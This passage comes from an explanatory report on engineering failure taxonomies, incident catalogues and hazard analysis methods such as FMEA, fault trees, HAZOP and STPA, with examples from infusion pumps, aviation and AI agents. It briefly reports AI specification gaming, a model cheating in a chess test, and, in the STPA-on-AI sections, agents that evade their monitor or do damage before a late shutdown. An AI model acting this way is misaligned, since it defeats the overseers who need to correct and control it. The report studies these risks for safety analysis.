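Safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 divide failures more simply. A *random* hardware failure happens when a part degrades. Engineers can't predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate from many identical parts. A *systematic* failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing process or the operating instructions, and it will recur in the same conditions until someone removes that cause. Under these standards all software failures are systematic, although Littlewood points out that the conditions that trigger them may occur at random times.

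This division mainly helps engineers choose remedies. A spare part protects well against random failures, but it may not help if it has the same design fault as the original, as happened on Ariane 5. The standards therefore set numerical targets for random hardware failures, but for systematic failures they prescribe methods of design, review and testing, which become stricter as the risk increases.

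Google's defective chips are hard to classify as systematic or random failures. A better manufacturing process would remove many of the defects, which makes them systematic. But chance decides which chips have them, and a second chip would usually give the right answer, so they behave more like random failures. To choose a remedy, an engineer needs to know whether a spare is likely to have the same fault at the same time, which can't be determined from the label alone.

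### Categories built from records

Avižienis and colleagues worked out their categories mainly from definitions. Several schemes published in 2026 start from records of actual failures and group similar ones. Such categories are more useful if different people would put the same failure in the same group. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

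Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, a study of AI agents (programs in which a language model plans actions and uses tools). They gathered 13,602 bug reports and repairs from 40 open-source projects. They could not read them all, so two of the researchers read a sample of 385 in batches of 25. They discussed unclear cases after each batch and grouped the results into 34 types of fault.

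Most of these faults had little to do with the model's reasoning. The largest group, 155 faults, concerned infrastructure, such as incompatible versions of software libraries and poor error handling, while 86 concerned reasoning and control. The difference may partly reflect the source, because users can easily report that a program will not install but may not notice that an agent has reasoned badly.

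The study's kappas of 0.83 and 0.86 measure agreement on which projects to include and what kind of project each one was, not on how to classify faults. The researchers settled the fault categories together as they went along, so their agreement does not show that an outsider would sort the faults the same way. They also surveyed 145 developers, who rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average. This shows that developers recognise the categories, but not that they would apply them consistently. One developer said that many failures were outputs that looked correct but were logically wrong, and suggested separating these from format errors.

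Shah and colleagues also looked for links between symptoms and causes. Of 28 failures to install a required library, 26 came from changes in the libraries that a project depended on. When an agent behaved strangely, the most common cause was poor tracking of its own state, which explained only 12 of 24 cases. The scheme is therefore a more reliable guide to the cause of installation failures, which is already fairly easy to guess, than to the cause of strange behavior.

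*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) classifies failures in gateways, which pass an application's requests to language models from several companies. It sorts failures by the system layer where they begin, from the network up to cost control, and by whether they are "loud" or "silent". A loud failure sets off ordinary monitoring. In a silent failure, the system reports success but delivers something wrong. The catalogue has only five entries, two from the researchers' own tests and three from public bug reports, and the researchers classified them themselves.

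Even with five entries, it is not always clear whether a failure is loud or silent. In one case, a gateway gave the same number to pieces of two tool requests, so the user's program joined them into one unusable string. Nothing seemed wrong until the next message, when an error that looked like a network problem appeared. Pandey and Singh classify this failure as silent, but someone who saw only the later error would call it loud.

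They conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but their two examples are weak support for this. They argue more convincingly that silent failures are missing from bug reports because people mostly report what their monitoring catches. If so, any taxonomy built from bug reports, including that of Shah and colleagues, will contain too few silent failures.

Language models can also write the categories. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that reads records of an agent's work and produces a list of failure types for that agent. Only three headings are the same in every list. They group failures by whether someone would make the repair in the software around the agents, in the role of one agent, or in the agents' knowledge of the subject.

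Four language models then label the same new records with these types. If their average kappa for the broad headings reaches 0.75 and the types cover enough of the failures, AdaMAST accepts the list. Otherwise it merges, adds or renames types and tries again, for up to five rounds. High agreement therefore results partly from the procedure, and Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not show the types are correct.

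One test of correctness compared the models' labels with those that four software engineers had given to 117 records. Agreement (kappa) was 0.725 for broad areas such as planning, but only about 0.34 for 20 detailed categories, which programmers usually need for a repair. The figure for broad areas ranged from 0.31 to 0.76, depending on how many models had to agree and how the models worked.

The lists for six kinds of task had little in common. On average, two lists shared 14 per cent of the types that appeared in either, which is about the overlap between two lists of 20 types with five in common. Cemri and colleagues take this as evidence that each system needs its own list, but their performance tests support this less clearly. A coding agent solved 35 of 50 tasks when it checked its work against its own list, 34 when it used a fixed list of 14 types, and 30 when it used free-form reflection.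 In another test, choosing the best of five attempts at a task, a list written for mathematics problems worked at least as well as the list written for that kind of task in all three set-ups.

### Sorting by the visible effect

*A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro, 2026) classifies failures by what an observer sees. A smart contract is a program that can hold and transfer money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Developers usually cannot change the program after release. The paper takes 23 failure modes from published work and renames them according to their effects, so "Frozen-Ether" becomes "Permanent Asset Lock".

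They then checked whether the list was complete, using 61 incidents on Ethereum from December 2025 onwards. They excluded 12 that did not begin in a contract, such as thefts of passwords or keys, six that lacked enough information, and one in which the contract had worked as designed. The remaining 42 all fitted existing modes. But some modes are very broad, which weakens the evidence that the list is complete. For example, "Inconsistent State Transition" covers any contract that runs successfully but produces an unintended result.

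Vidal and colleagues did not measure agreement between independent raters. They settled disagreements by discussion and acknowledge that outsiders might classify borderline cases differently.

In the incident where the contract had worked as designed, someone used many false identities to abuse a reward scheme. This resembles specification gaming, with a person in place of the optimiser. Vidal and colleagues put it out of scope, although it could count as a failure under Avižienis and colleagues' broader definition.

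### One event, several labels

Pandey and Singh's other silent failure shows how the schemes fit together. Two requests from the same conversation each read its history, added a message and saved the result. The second save overwrote the first, so a message disappeared. The model then answered from an incomplete history, although every request reported success.

Under the 2004 scheme, this was a human-made software fault introduced during development, and the resulting failure was wrong content delivered without a warning. Under the safety standards, it would be a systematic failure. For Pandey and Singh, it was a silent failure in the layer that keeps track of conversations. AdaMAST would presumably place it in the software around the agents, because the repair belongs there. These labels can all be correct, since some describe the cause and others describe the effect or the repair.

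Shah and colleagues' scheme has one category for poor coordination of simultaneous tasks and another for errors in an agent's state, and the lost message could go in either.

The same failure can also be rated more serious under one scheme than another. Vidal and colleagues rank failures mainly by whether they corrupt the ledger. They give a critical rating to an arithmetic overflow in a contract called Truebit, which let someone obtain tokens for almost nothing in January 2026. An earlier accident permanently locked users out of their funds in a group of Parity wallets. Far more money was involved, but the accident gets the lowest of five ratings because the ledger still recorded the funds correctly. Vidal and colleagues agree that a ranking by financial loss would place it higher.

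Differences in vocabulary add to the confusion. Feinbube and colleagues note that "error" in a standard software engineering glossary means what Avižienis and colleagues call a fault. In their own survey of 156 papers, two reviewers independently labelled each paper by whether it described faults, the conditions that activate them ("activations"), errors or failures. Their first labels differed on 73 papers, although they had agreed on the definitions beforehand. The differing labels usually overlapped, as when one reviewer chose "faults" and the other chose "faults" and "activations".

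### Eight cases compared

Engineers can also sort failures by where the argument from specification to requirement went wrong. The table does this for eight cases, and also shows what triggered each failure and whether anyone received a useful signal.

| Case | Where the argument broke | Trigger | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Domain assumption: the valve moves as commanded | Valve stuck open | Misleading: the light went out |
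| Therac-25 at Tyler, 1986 | Program: it missed a correction | Operator edited within 8 seconds | Misleading: unexplained message and a low dose reading |
| Warsaw, 1993 | Domain assumption: a landed aircraft presses on its wheels or spins them | Fast, banked landing on a wet runway | Pilot found that the brakes did not work |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Domain assumption about velocity, and a specification to shut down after any error | Faster horizontal flight than on Ariane 4 | Diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data |
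| GenProg's patches, 2012 | Specification: the tests did not protect existing features | Search through many patches | None: the tests passed |
| OpenAI's boat, 2016 | Specification: points stood in for progress | Training for a high score | None in the score, but plain to anyone watching |
| Google's defective chips | Hardware: occasional wrong results | Particular sequences of instructions | None |
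| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Program: many processor cores competed for a lock | Reduced capacity, extra traffic and the daily peak | Servers stopped responding |

Ariane 5 needs two entries in the second column because the rocket might have survived if either the old assumption had held or the specification had not required a shutdown. Other investigators might add a second entry for other failures, such as Microsoft's, where the planned maintenance relied on the assumption that the remaining servers could carry the load.

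None of the cases has a break in the requirement itself. After an accident, people usually feel they had wanted the missing protection all along, even if nobody wrote it down, so they tend to blame the specification.

The last column would lose information if it allowed only "loud" and "silent". The light at Three Mile Island, for example, was worse than no signal. The 2004 scheme handles this better because it recognizes that the warning mechanism can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure.

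Neither the table nor larger catalogues can show which kinds of failure are most common, because both over-represent dramatic and well-documented cases, which make the best examples.

### Why a catalogue does not give a rate

The RISKS Digest, an online forum that the computer scientist Peter Neumann began moderating in 1985, publishes accounts of harm and near misses involving computers. Readers send in news stories and their own experiences, and a moderator chooses what to include. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, accepts reports from anyone. Many are news articles. Its editors decide whether each report describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, and group reports of the same event.

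Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples began in 2018 with 30 cases, mostly from earlier lists, and later gained 20 more through a public form. She includes only clear exploits and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising or ineffective.

An event therefore enters a catalogue only if someone notices it, recognises its cause, reports it and persuades an editor that it belongs. The RISKS Digest will tend to miss routine faults that no reader finds interesting, and the AI Incident Database will miss harm that never reaches a journalist. Krakovna's list cannot include exploits that nobody discovered. It also omits the training runs in which nothing went wrong, which researchers would need to calculate how often exploits occur.

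Uneven reporting can make the rarer of two kinds of failure look more common. Suppose 100 loud failures and 1,000 silent ones happen in a year. If people report half of the loud failures and 1 per cent of the silent ones, a catalogue will contain 50 loud failures and 10 silent ones. Loud failures will look five times as common as silent ones, although they are a tenth as common.

Something similar may have happened with smart contracts. The 42 recent incidents fell into only eight of the 23 failure modes, and 29 of them were in two. When Vidal and colleagues sorted an existing catalogue of contract vulnerabilities by their likely effects, the entries covered 21 modes. They attribute the difference to public trackers, which mostly record thefts and other financial losses, not contracts that waste resources or become unavailable. The trackers can also be wrong about causes. One listed an incident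 as the theft of a private key, but a later investigation found that the contract had failed to control who could use it.

A rise in the number of entries is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. Google could estimate the rate of defective chips because it knew how many chips it had and tested them systematically. No public catalogue of AI incidents has an equivalent count of how often people used the systems without harm.

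Catalogues are better evidence that a failure can happen at all. One documented case refutes a claim that a failure is impossible and gives engineers a specific condition to test. A long list can also change how people judge a remedy. Someone who reads only about the boat in the lagoon may think that OpenAI just needed to change the scoring, but after reading 50 such cases, it is harder to believe that designers will anticipate every loophole.

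## How do engineers look for failures before they happen?

A catalogue can only contain failures that have already happened. To find a failure before it hurts anyone, engineers carry out a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. They have several methods for this, and one may miss a danger that another finds.

A hospital infusion pump is a good example because its job is simple. It pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate and must not deliver an overdose. According to *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, its main parts are a small computer, the pumping mechanism, sensors, an alarm, and input and display devices. In *Infusion Pumps*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attributes many of the reported problems with these pumps to poor design and engineering, which can also lead users to make mistakes.

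### Going through the parts

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system, works out how each could fail, and traces the effects. For instance, an infusion pump's keypad can suffer from "key bounce", in which one press registers as two. In one of the FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, a user enters 10 mL an hour and the pump registers 100. The harm depends on which key bounces. In a manufacturer's warning reproduced in *Human Error?*, 4.8 mL an hour becomes 44.8 because the 4 repeats. If the 8 had repeated instead, the rate would have been 4.88, which would probably have made no difference to the patient.

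The team then examines the other parts. A valve may break and let the drug run in freely, the motor may stop, or the alarm's speaker may go silent. Examining parts one at a time works poorly for the speaker, because its silence does no harm until something else goes wrong and the nurse needs the alarm.

The list can become long, so teams usually rank its entries. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for how often it occurs (O), and for how hard it is to detect in time (D). They then calculate a *risk priority number*, or RPN, as in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (2025):

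RPN = S × O × D

Suppose a team scores a broken valve 10 for severity because it could kill the patient, 2 for likelihood because valves rarely break, and 2 for difficulty of detection because a nurse would probably notice in time. A stiff key that sometimes needs a second press is a nuisance, and the team gives it a 4 on all three scales.

Broken valve: 10 × 2 × 2 = 40

Stiff key: 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

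The team would deal with the stiff key first. The formula goes wrong because the ratings are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the ratings has no clear meaning. The order also depends on guesses. If the ward is busy and the team rates detection of the broken valve at 5 instead of 2, its score rises to 100 and the valve moves to the top of the list.

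American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook in April 2019, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*. Teams now look up the three ratings in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity. Hospitals still use the old number, for example in *Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs* (2026).

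Hospital teams often list the steps of a procedure instead of the parts of a machine, so the analysis includes people's mistakes. A review, *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, includes one such study of continuous drug infusions. The steps with the highest scores were preparing the infusion (314), programming the pump (269) and calculating the dose (234). None of these scores is the product of three whole numbers from 1 to 10 (269 is prime), so the team presumably averaged or added up several ratings. The people who gave the ratings may have disagreed widely, which a single score such as 269 would not show.

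### Working back from the accident

In *fault tree analysis*, engineers start from the accident. For example, they write "the patient receives an overdose" at the top of a page and list what could directly cause it, such as a broken valve or a flow rate that is too high. They then list the causes of each cause, until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. They join events with an OR if any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and with an AND if all of them have to happen. For rare events, the probabilities under an OR roughly add up, and those under an AND multiply if the events are independent.

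Suppose a nurse enters a rate ten times too high on a made-up pump with two safeguards. The software rejects any rate above the limit for the drug, and a separate sensor closes the line if the drug flows faster than that limit. Each safeguard fails on one occasion in 10,000. An overdose requires both to fail:

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables the other one too. Both might take their limits from the same table of drugs, for example, and someone might have loaded the wrong table. The calculation becomes:

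Shared cause: 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005

Separate causes: (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000000009

Total: about 5 in a million

The risk is about 500 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third safeguard that used the same table would hardly help, but halving the share of common failures would halve the risk.

Even if only 1 in 10,000 of each safeguard's failures had a shared cause, that cause would add as much risk as all the separate causes combined (0.0001 × 0.0001 again). To confirm from experience that the share was so small, engineers would have to examine tens of thousands of failures, so in practice they have to argue from the design that the safeguards have nothing important in common.

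*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an airliner in which one fault disabled the protection against it. The maker of the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so its valves could not move. Multiplying the chance of a battery fault by the chance of a ventilation fault would have given far too low an estimate of the risk, because the first fault caused the second.

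A fault tree contains only the accidents and causes that engineers think of. They can include a nurse's mistake or a programming error, but they may have little basis for estimating its probability. Leveson and Thomas argue that calculating the probability of failure does not suit people or software at all, because neither fails at random. Littlewood would disagree about software, since the conditions that trigger a fault can arise at random.

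### Guide words

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks at flows instead of parts. The team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late", to each flow, then looks for anything that could cause the deviation each word describes. The guide words also work for flows of information, such as the pump's warnings. The causes in this table come from the FDA's 2014 guidance for manufacturers and its list of reported problems.

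| Guide word | Drug flowing to the patient | Warnings reaching the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| No | A kinked tube blocks it | The speaker has failed |
| More | The pump is far above the patient, so the drug runs in by gravity | There are so many that the nurse ignores them |
| Less | The drug leaks from a loose connection | The volume is too low |
| Reverse | The pump is far below the patient, so fluid siphons back | No obvious meaning |
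| Late | The nurse presses "Power" instead of "Start" next to it and has to enter the settings again | The low-battery alarm comes too late to prevent a shutdown |

Two of the deviations under "more" and "reverse" occur because someone has put a working pump at the wrong height. A team that checked the pump part by part might easily miss them, because no part has failed. The excess of warnings is similarly easy to miss, since each warning may be correct.

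However, a deviation is a departure from what the designers intended, so the team needs to know what they intended. The FDA has also received reports of pumps whose screens do not make the units clear, so a nurse may enter a patient's weight in pounds when the pump uses kilograms. If the pump calculates the rate from the weight, it delivers exactly that rate, and a team that compares the flow with the calculated rate will find no deviation. To find the error, the team would have to compare the flow with what the patient needs, which the pump has no data on.

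### Looking for failures of control

Leveson treats accidents as failures to control a system, whether or not anything in it breaks. She and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars because the ferry was moving, so nobody could drive them off.

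*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), the method based on this view, has four steps:

1. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the *hazards*, states of the system that could lead to those losses. For the pump, the loss is a patient's injury or death, and one hazard is that the drug enters the body faster than is safe. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: the drug must not enter faster than is safe.
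2. They draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A doctor prescribes the drug, a nurse programs the pump, and the software drives the motor. Readings and alarms go back to the nurse.
3. They go through the commands, which they call control actions, and work out when each would be unsafe.
4. They look for reasons why someone or something might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its effect.

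In the third step, engineers consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- Nobody gives a command that safety requires. The nurse does not stop the pump when the patient's breathing slows.
- Someone gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances. The nurse starts the pump at too high a rate for this patient.
- A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. A patient who can request extra doses asks for one before the last has taken full effect.
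- A command lasts too long or stops too soon. The software keeps the motor running after the patient has had the full dose.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". They are complete only in the sense that any unsafe command will fit one of them. The second is very broad, since it includes commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. An engineer still has to think of the circumstances that make a command unsafe.

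The confusion between pounds and kilograms belongs in the second category. Suppose a patient weighs 70 kg, or 154 pounds, and the nurse types 154. The keypad registers the number correctly, the software calculates a rate for someone who weighs 154 kg, and the motor delivers that rate accurately. The patient receives 2.2 times the right dose even though nothing has broken. As at Warsaw, the machine meets its specification but relies on a false assumption, in this case that the number is in kilograms.

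In the fourth step, engineers would look at what the nurse knows and what the screen shows, and find that the screen does not show the unit. They might consider a check for impossible weights, but it would not catch this error, because some adults do weigh 154 kg. A safer pump would display the unit clearly and compare the entered weight with the one in the hospital's records.

The fourth step depends heavily on the analysts' ideas. Masci, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Hazard Analysis Method for Systematic Identification of Safety Requirements*, tried to make it more systematic for the screens and controls of medical devices. They mention a diabetes app that its makers recalled because turning the phone sideways could reset the recommended insulin dose. Their version of STPA adds 16 kinds of design flaw to look for, such as feedback that comes too late or a control the user cannot undo.

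Masci and colleagues tried the method on an experimental radiation therapy machine that another team had already analysed with standard STPA. For a single unsafe command, starting treatment with no patient ready, they found seven issues that the first team had not reported. In one, the machine is slow to respond to the start button, so the operator presses it several times, and the machine treats every press as a new command. Masci and colleagues had the earlier team's results, so the comparison was not blind. But both teams worked from the same design documents, so the first team's list was clearly incomplete.

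Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, though they are its leading advocates. Manufacturers can use more than one method. In its pump guidance, the FDA mentions FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, asks manufacturers to consider common-cause failures and foreseeable misuse, and advises them to consult complaints and recalls of similar pumps.

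### What has no equivalent in an AI model

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI models. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measured rates. The pump's motor has one function and a few familiar ways to fail. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, which consists mainly of billions of numbers set by training. Engineers cannot say what most of these numbers are for, or what it would mean for one to fail.

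Engineers can still make such a list for the ordinary software and hardware around the model, and it is worth making because faults there can change how the model behaves. Khlaaf mentions a case where a coding error caused uncontrolled acceleration.

Fault trees also need probabilities. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but the result may not apply outside that test. In Phan and colleagues' chess test, changing one sentence of the prompt removed most of the cheating, and it is hard to say which of the two rates an engineer should use. Khlaaf adds that without reliable figures, it is hard to decide how much risk from a particular hazard is tolerable.

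HAZOP depends on engineers stating clearly what each flow is meant to do. They know how much drug should reach the patient each hour, but a developer usually can't say as exactly what a model should answer. "More" and "less" are therefore hard to apply to a model, except for things a developer can specify, such as how many files an agent may open.

Khlaaf's remedy is to define an *operational design domain*, an idea from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in clear weather. For an AI system, it would cover the application, the users, the data and the people whom mistakes could harm. Developers would then assess each intended use separately, much as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. This would give engineers something definite to analyse. But companies sell general-purpose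 models for uses they cannot list, so much of the work would fall to the businesses that build products on them.

Khlaaf also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended. Much AI safety research aims to make models follow human intentions and values. In the reference model's terms, such research may help a system meet its requirement, but the requirement may leave out a danger, as it did for the barrier that let people into the park but not out.

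### STPA on AI systems

STPA is easier to transfer to AI because it starts from losses and commands, so engineers can treat the whole model as one component. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that leading developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius then applied STPA's four steps to the safeguards around an AI agent inside a company.

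*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compiles prompts to help engineers with the fourth step. The prompts link common reasons control fails, such as a controller's false picture of what it controls, to particular features of AI. They cover a simple arrangement during operation, but do not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems with no single controller.

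The most detailed application is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which uses public documents to model a typical AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. One unsafe control action is that the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has done damage. In one scenario, the team recognises the danger, but its approval procedure takes too long. In another, the warning is waiting in a queue. Engineers could find the same two problems on a hospital ward.

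Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. They used one of these to check whether the published rules assign every responsibility to someone. They found a named authority that could extend a model's use before an audit, but none that could restrict that use. Companies may still have such an authority, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

They used the other method to look at how ordinary variations in people's work might combine. The same policies control the developer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring system. A company under pressure to work faster may grant more exceptions, switch off alarms that seem useless and leave reviewers with more code to check, all at the same time. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of these safeguards would repeat the mistake in the two-safeguard calculation, because the same pressure weakens them all.

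Carlucci and colleagues were able to apply STPA without changing it, but they did not estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, which engineers would normally want. Safety-critical industries base such estimates on records of past operation, which AI companies do not publish. The team therefore did not rank the hazards. They also expect that other analysts would draw the control structure differently and find other hazards.

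Engineers now use language models for some of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest scenarios and another to group them, and they caution that this may have influenced which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out hazard analysis. The hazards include a report released with unresolved errors, an unlogged call to the model, and a system description altered to steer the analysis.

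An AI agent, unlike an infusion pump, may look for a way round its limits. Carlucci and colleagues note that their method for ordinary variations assumes nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards. In STPA, engineers can include a scenario in which an agent evades its monitor, but they have to think of how it might do so, and an optimiser can try far more possibilities than they can. Engineers can also use an optimiser to search for failures themselves. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues trained one to steer simulated ships into the path of a vessel whose collision-avoidance system they were testing.

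## How well do hazard analysis, testing and proof find failures nobody expected?

A hazard analysis produces a list of dangers, but the list can't show which dangers the team missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes analysts identified with the accidents reported over the system's lifetime. Researchers more often compare one method's list with another's, which shows where the lists differ, but both methods may have missed the same dangers.

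### Two teams, one procedure

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked the results of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines parts or steps one at a time, against real incidents. Two teams of seven, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses, had separately analysed how two hospitals in the same English trust used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into much the same main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures.

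Only 17 failures were on both teams' lists, and the teams gave none of them the same risk priority number. The number for a dose given at the wrong time was 100 on one list and 576 on the other. No failure ranked in the top five on both lists.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count the fish in a lake: they mark one catch and see how many marked fish are in the next. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If it also found 34 per cent of all the failures there were to find, the total is:

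50 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 147

The teams found 83 different failures between them (50 + 50 − 17), which leaves about 64 that neither found. The real number could be higher, because both teams probably found the obvious failures, which inflates the overlap. It could also be lower, because the teams described failures in different detail, which may have hidden some matches.

The hospitals' incident database confirmed that the teams had missed some failures. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of kinds that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. A missed dose is easy to imagine, but the teams seem to have concentrated on what could go wrong when staff gave the drug and overlooked the possibility that nobody would give it.

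Disagreement over scores may be easier to reduce. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 failures individually, and for half of them the scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* reports that scores varied less after physicists rewrote vague entries as concrete scenarios. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, two groups' risk numbers differed significantly in only 5 per cent of cases. But better wording cannot help with failures missing from the list, and the British staff added four of these when they met to discuss their scores.

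Many analyses never take place. According to *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff at a children's hospital completed 8 of 19 proposed analyses in six months and dropped 7 because the participants had no time.

### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find did not hold when Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, analysed a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA produced 22. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 as common to both, which makes 30 different hazards. (Two of STPA's hazards each matched two of FMEA's, so 11 of STPA's had no counterpart, although the paper's diagram shows 9.)

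Eight hazards were found only with FMEA, including failures to switch between manual and automatic braking. Only STPA identified cases in which the car brakes for no reason.

Sulaman, who did the STPA alone, had about five years of research experience, while Beer, who did the FMEA alone, had 20 years in industry, so differences between the results could come from the analysts as well as the methods. About 62 per cent of the FMEA hazards also appeared in the STPA list, whereas the two hospital teams shared only 34 per cent of their failures even though both used FMEA. The comparison is loose because the systems and the ways of matching entries were different, but it suggests that the choice of analysts can matter as much as the choice of method.

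In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. Every group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA, applying each technique to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance). STPA produced 44 per cent of the safety requirements, FMEA 33 per cent and fault trees 23 per cent.

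These shares add up to 100 per cent, so they measure the relative length of the lists. Three methods that found the same requirements would have scored 33 per cent each. STPA took longest, at an average of 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA, so it produced only about 10 per cent more requirements per minute than FMEA. Most of the students were new to safety analysis, and nobody tested whether the extra requirements would have prevented an accident. A member of the research group was developing software to support STPA.

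Counts from different methods may not measure the same thing. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) includes a study that applied both FMEA and STPA to one kind of treatment. FMEA gave 132 failure modes, while STPA gave 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could lead to them. Which method appears to have found more depends on whether the failure modes are compared with the unsafe control actions or with the scenarios.

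STPA's advocates have better evidence from an exercise by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body. Several teams analysed a nuclear plant design by different methods, and only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. However, the exercise tested the methods against only one accident, and engineers presenting work sponsored by the institute told the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, that no single method was sufficient. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites newer studies of ships and robots. Two concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards best, but others recommended using it with an older method.

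*A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Ladkin, 2014) discusses how Leveson and colleagues used STPA to rework an example from an aviation guideline. Ladkin agrees that engineers need something better than the traditional methods, but is wary of generalising from one example.

The deeper disagreement is about probability. Leveson argues that fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she adds that probabilistic risk analysis did poorly in the few scientific evaluations of it. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that engineers cannot avoid using probability, because they cannot predict what will trigger a software fault.

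Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. A regulator needs an estimated probability of an accident, not only a list of hazards, to judge whether a reactor is safe enough to run. But that estimate will be too low if the list behind it leaves out a major hazard.

### What a trial without failures can show

Testing does not require a list of possible failures, because a program can fail in a trial for a reason nobody thought of. But showing that failures are rare can take a very long time. If a program fails at a constant rate, as in the leap-day calculation, engineers need about 3/λ hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the trial takes about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would need 340 years. If the program fails and someone corrects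 it, the count has to start again, because the corrected program is a different one.

Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, with or without built-in redundancy. Testing is practical for less demanding targets. For example, engineers need about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure to support a claim that a reactor's shutdown system fails at most once in 10,000 demands.

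The simulated demands also have to resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a digital system's success in one situation is poor evidence that it will succeed in a similar one. Engineers can infer that a bridge that has carried ten tonnes will carry nine, but a program that handles 28 February correctly may fail on 29 February.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

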